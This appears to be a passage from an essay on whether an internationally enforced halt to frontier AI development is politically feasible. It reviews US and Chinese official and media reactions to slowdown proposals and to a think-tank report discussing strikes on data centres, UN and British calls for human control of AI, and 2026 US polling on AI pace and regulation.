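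In November Trump said that he didn't mind guardrails if they kept the United States from falling far behind China. Later that month he said that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Statements that change this quickly are a poor basis for predicting policy. His aim of staying ahead of China has been steadier, and it is relevant to an enforced halt.

Anyone who threatened the United States would face a government whose leader describes AI as a contest with one winner. In the compliance formula, that makes the gain from continuing very large, so only a strong threat would work. If the United States made the threat instead, other countries would hardly believe that it wanted a general halt while its president promised that American progress would continue. They would suspect that the halt was meant only for them.

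### China's reading of the slowdown

Many Chinese commentators already suspect this of pacing, a much gentler idea. In the Global Times article, Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, describes the call for a slowdown as an attempt by the leading companies to turn a short lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. Liu Dian of Fudan University expects audits and safety tests to slow smaller competitors more than the leaders, who can afford them. Global Times contrasts this with China's open models, which anyone can download and adapt and which account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face.

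The same suspicion exists outside state media, which have an obvious reason to be hostile. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that Amodei was trying to hold on to "a vanishing market lead".

The official Chinese response was narrower. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper sound global governance of AI. According to Global Times, he was answering a reporter's question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. Guo was objecting to China being treated as the danger, though some reports present his remark as a rejection of the slowdown. His answer leaves open whether China would accept a limit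 that bound both countries equally.

There were signs of interest in steps short of stopping or slowing AI development. Before Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting, planned for 24 September, the consultant Paul Triolo thought Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models. But he thought any agreement was a long way off, because the two countries hadn't settled basic questions such as which models to test and how. George Chen of The Asia Group, another consultancy, expected talks on keeping AI from being used as a weapon and on stopping criminals and terrorists from misusing it. But he said China "does not need U.S. permission" to speed up or slow down.

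Amodei's terms help explain the poor reception. He wants China to accept a speed limit while the United States keeps denying it advanced chips. A country that is penalized whether or not it complies gains nothing from complying. In the earlier formula, the chance of punishment despite compliance, *a*, is then 1, and no threat is strong enough to secure compliance. Chip controls could work as an incentive if Washington offered to relax them in return for inspections, much as the MIRI draft would for countries that join, but not while their stated purpose is to keep China behind.

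### China's reading of strikes on data centres

Chinese reactions to the Stokes report on keeping China from reaching AGI first are more direct evidence of how China would receive a threat of force. The day after Stokes discussed the report at an online event on 3 September, the Chinese news site Guancha published a commentary titled *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), roughly "'Extremely reckless': US think tank proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres".

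Guancha treats the data centres as civilian infrastructure and accuses Stokes of using a technology that doesn't yet exist to justify attacking them. It accepts that a think tank's report isn't a government decision, but argues that discussing such strikes openly still poisons relations. The American arms analyst William Hartung called the idea "extremely reckless" and warned of a hot war between two nuclear powers. Guancha also highlights Stokes's admission that for decades American intelligence agencies haven't been organised to steal technical secrets. Public debate about threats thus also reveals the enforcer's weaknesses to the target.

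The commentary doesn't represent the Chinese government's position. It was also responding to a plan under which the United States would keep developing AI, so it doesn't show how China would see force behind a ban that applied to everyone. But it does show that readers abroad may not distinguish such a ban from a plan that exempts the United States. The headline described a report that recommended an exercise to study intervention as a proposal to strike. Supporters of an enforced halt would have to convince a suspicious audience that they also meant to stop American companies, which would be hard unless those companies had already stopped.

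None of these reactions came from a government facing an ultimatum. Governments often defy a threat in public and then give way, as the Soviet Union did over Cuba in 1962, four days after denouncing the American blockade as aggression. But Iran's position hardened after it was bombed. Chinese officials' and commentators' responses to an essay or a think-tank report are useful evidence of how they interpret American motives, but they can't establish whether China would give way or harden its position as a deadline approached.

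### Britain and the United Nations

Other governments have been more willing to agree on principles. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must remain in charge of AI, according to the FLI statement *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The same day, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" the next day, and on 23 September Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. In November, Guterres gave countries a year to develop a global framework for managing the risks.

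British Prime Minister Andy Burnham made a similar appeal on 30 November, asking nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. He indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law.

These calls show that many states would probably join an agreement without being threatened. But most of them have little frontier AI, so they would give up far less by joining than the United States or China would. The proposals also leave out what would happen to a country that refused.

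Aguirre, who runs FLI, asks every country to license AI systems before companies develop or release them, to make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and to halt work on AI that improves itself. Companies that can't meet basic safety requirements would lose access to the country's market. This goes much further than the six-month pause FLI requested in 2023, but a country can impose these penalties within its own territory. A large group of importing countries could pressure American and Chinese companies by restricting market access, with very little risk of war. This pressure would have less effect on a government that wanted AI mainly for its armed forces.

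### What the public supports

Americans are more worried about the pace of AI than their president is. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults taken in late September, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8% thought it was too slow, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The share who thought it was too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

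How many people want to stop AI depends on what else the pollster offers them. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for the bill that Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar, which combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow development and not stop it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters by an advocacy group, made people choose between two policies at a time:

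| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

The last two rows probably explain most of the disagreement between the polls. A ban is popular when the alternative is doing nothing, but people prefer safety standards to a ban by three to one. Much of the support for a halt may therefore be support for any serious action, and it could shrink if Congress passed strong safety rules.

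People who support slowing AI down also may not support coercing other countries to do so. The questions above are about rules for AI in general or for American companies, and they don't mention sanctions, sabotage or air strikes. A Politico poll came a little closer by asking whether the United States should slow down if it might fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. An enforced halt might win over some of the doubters, since it is supposed to stop rivals as well, but they would also have to accept a risk of war, which the question left out.
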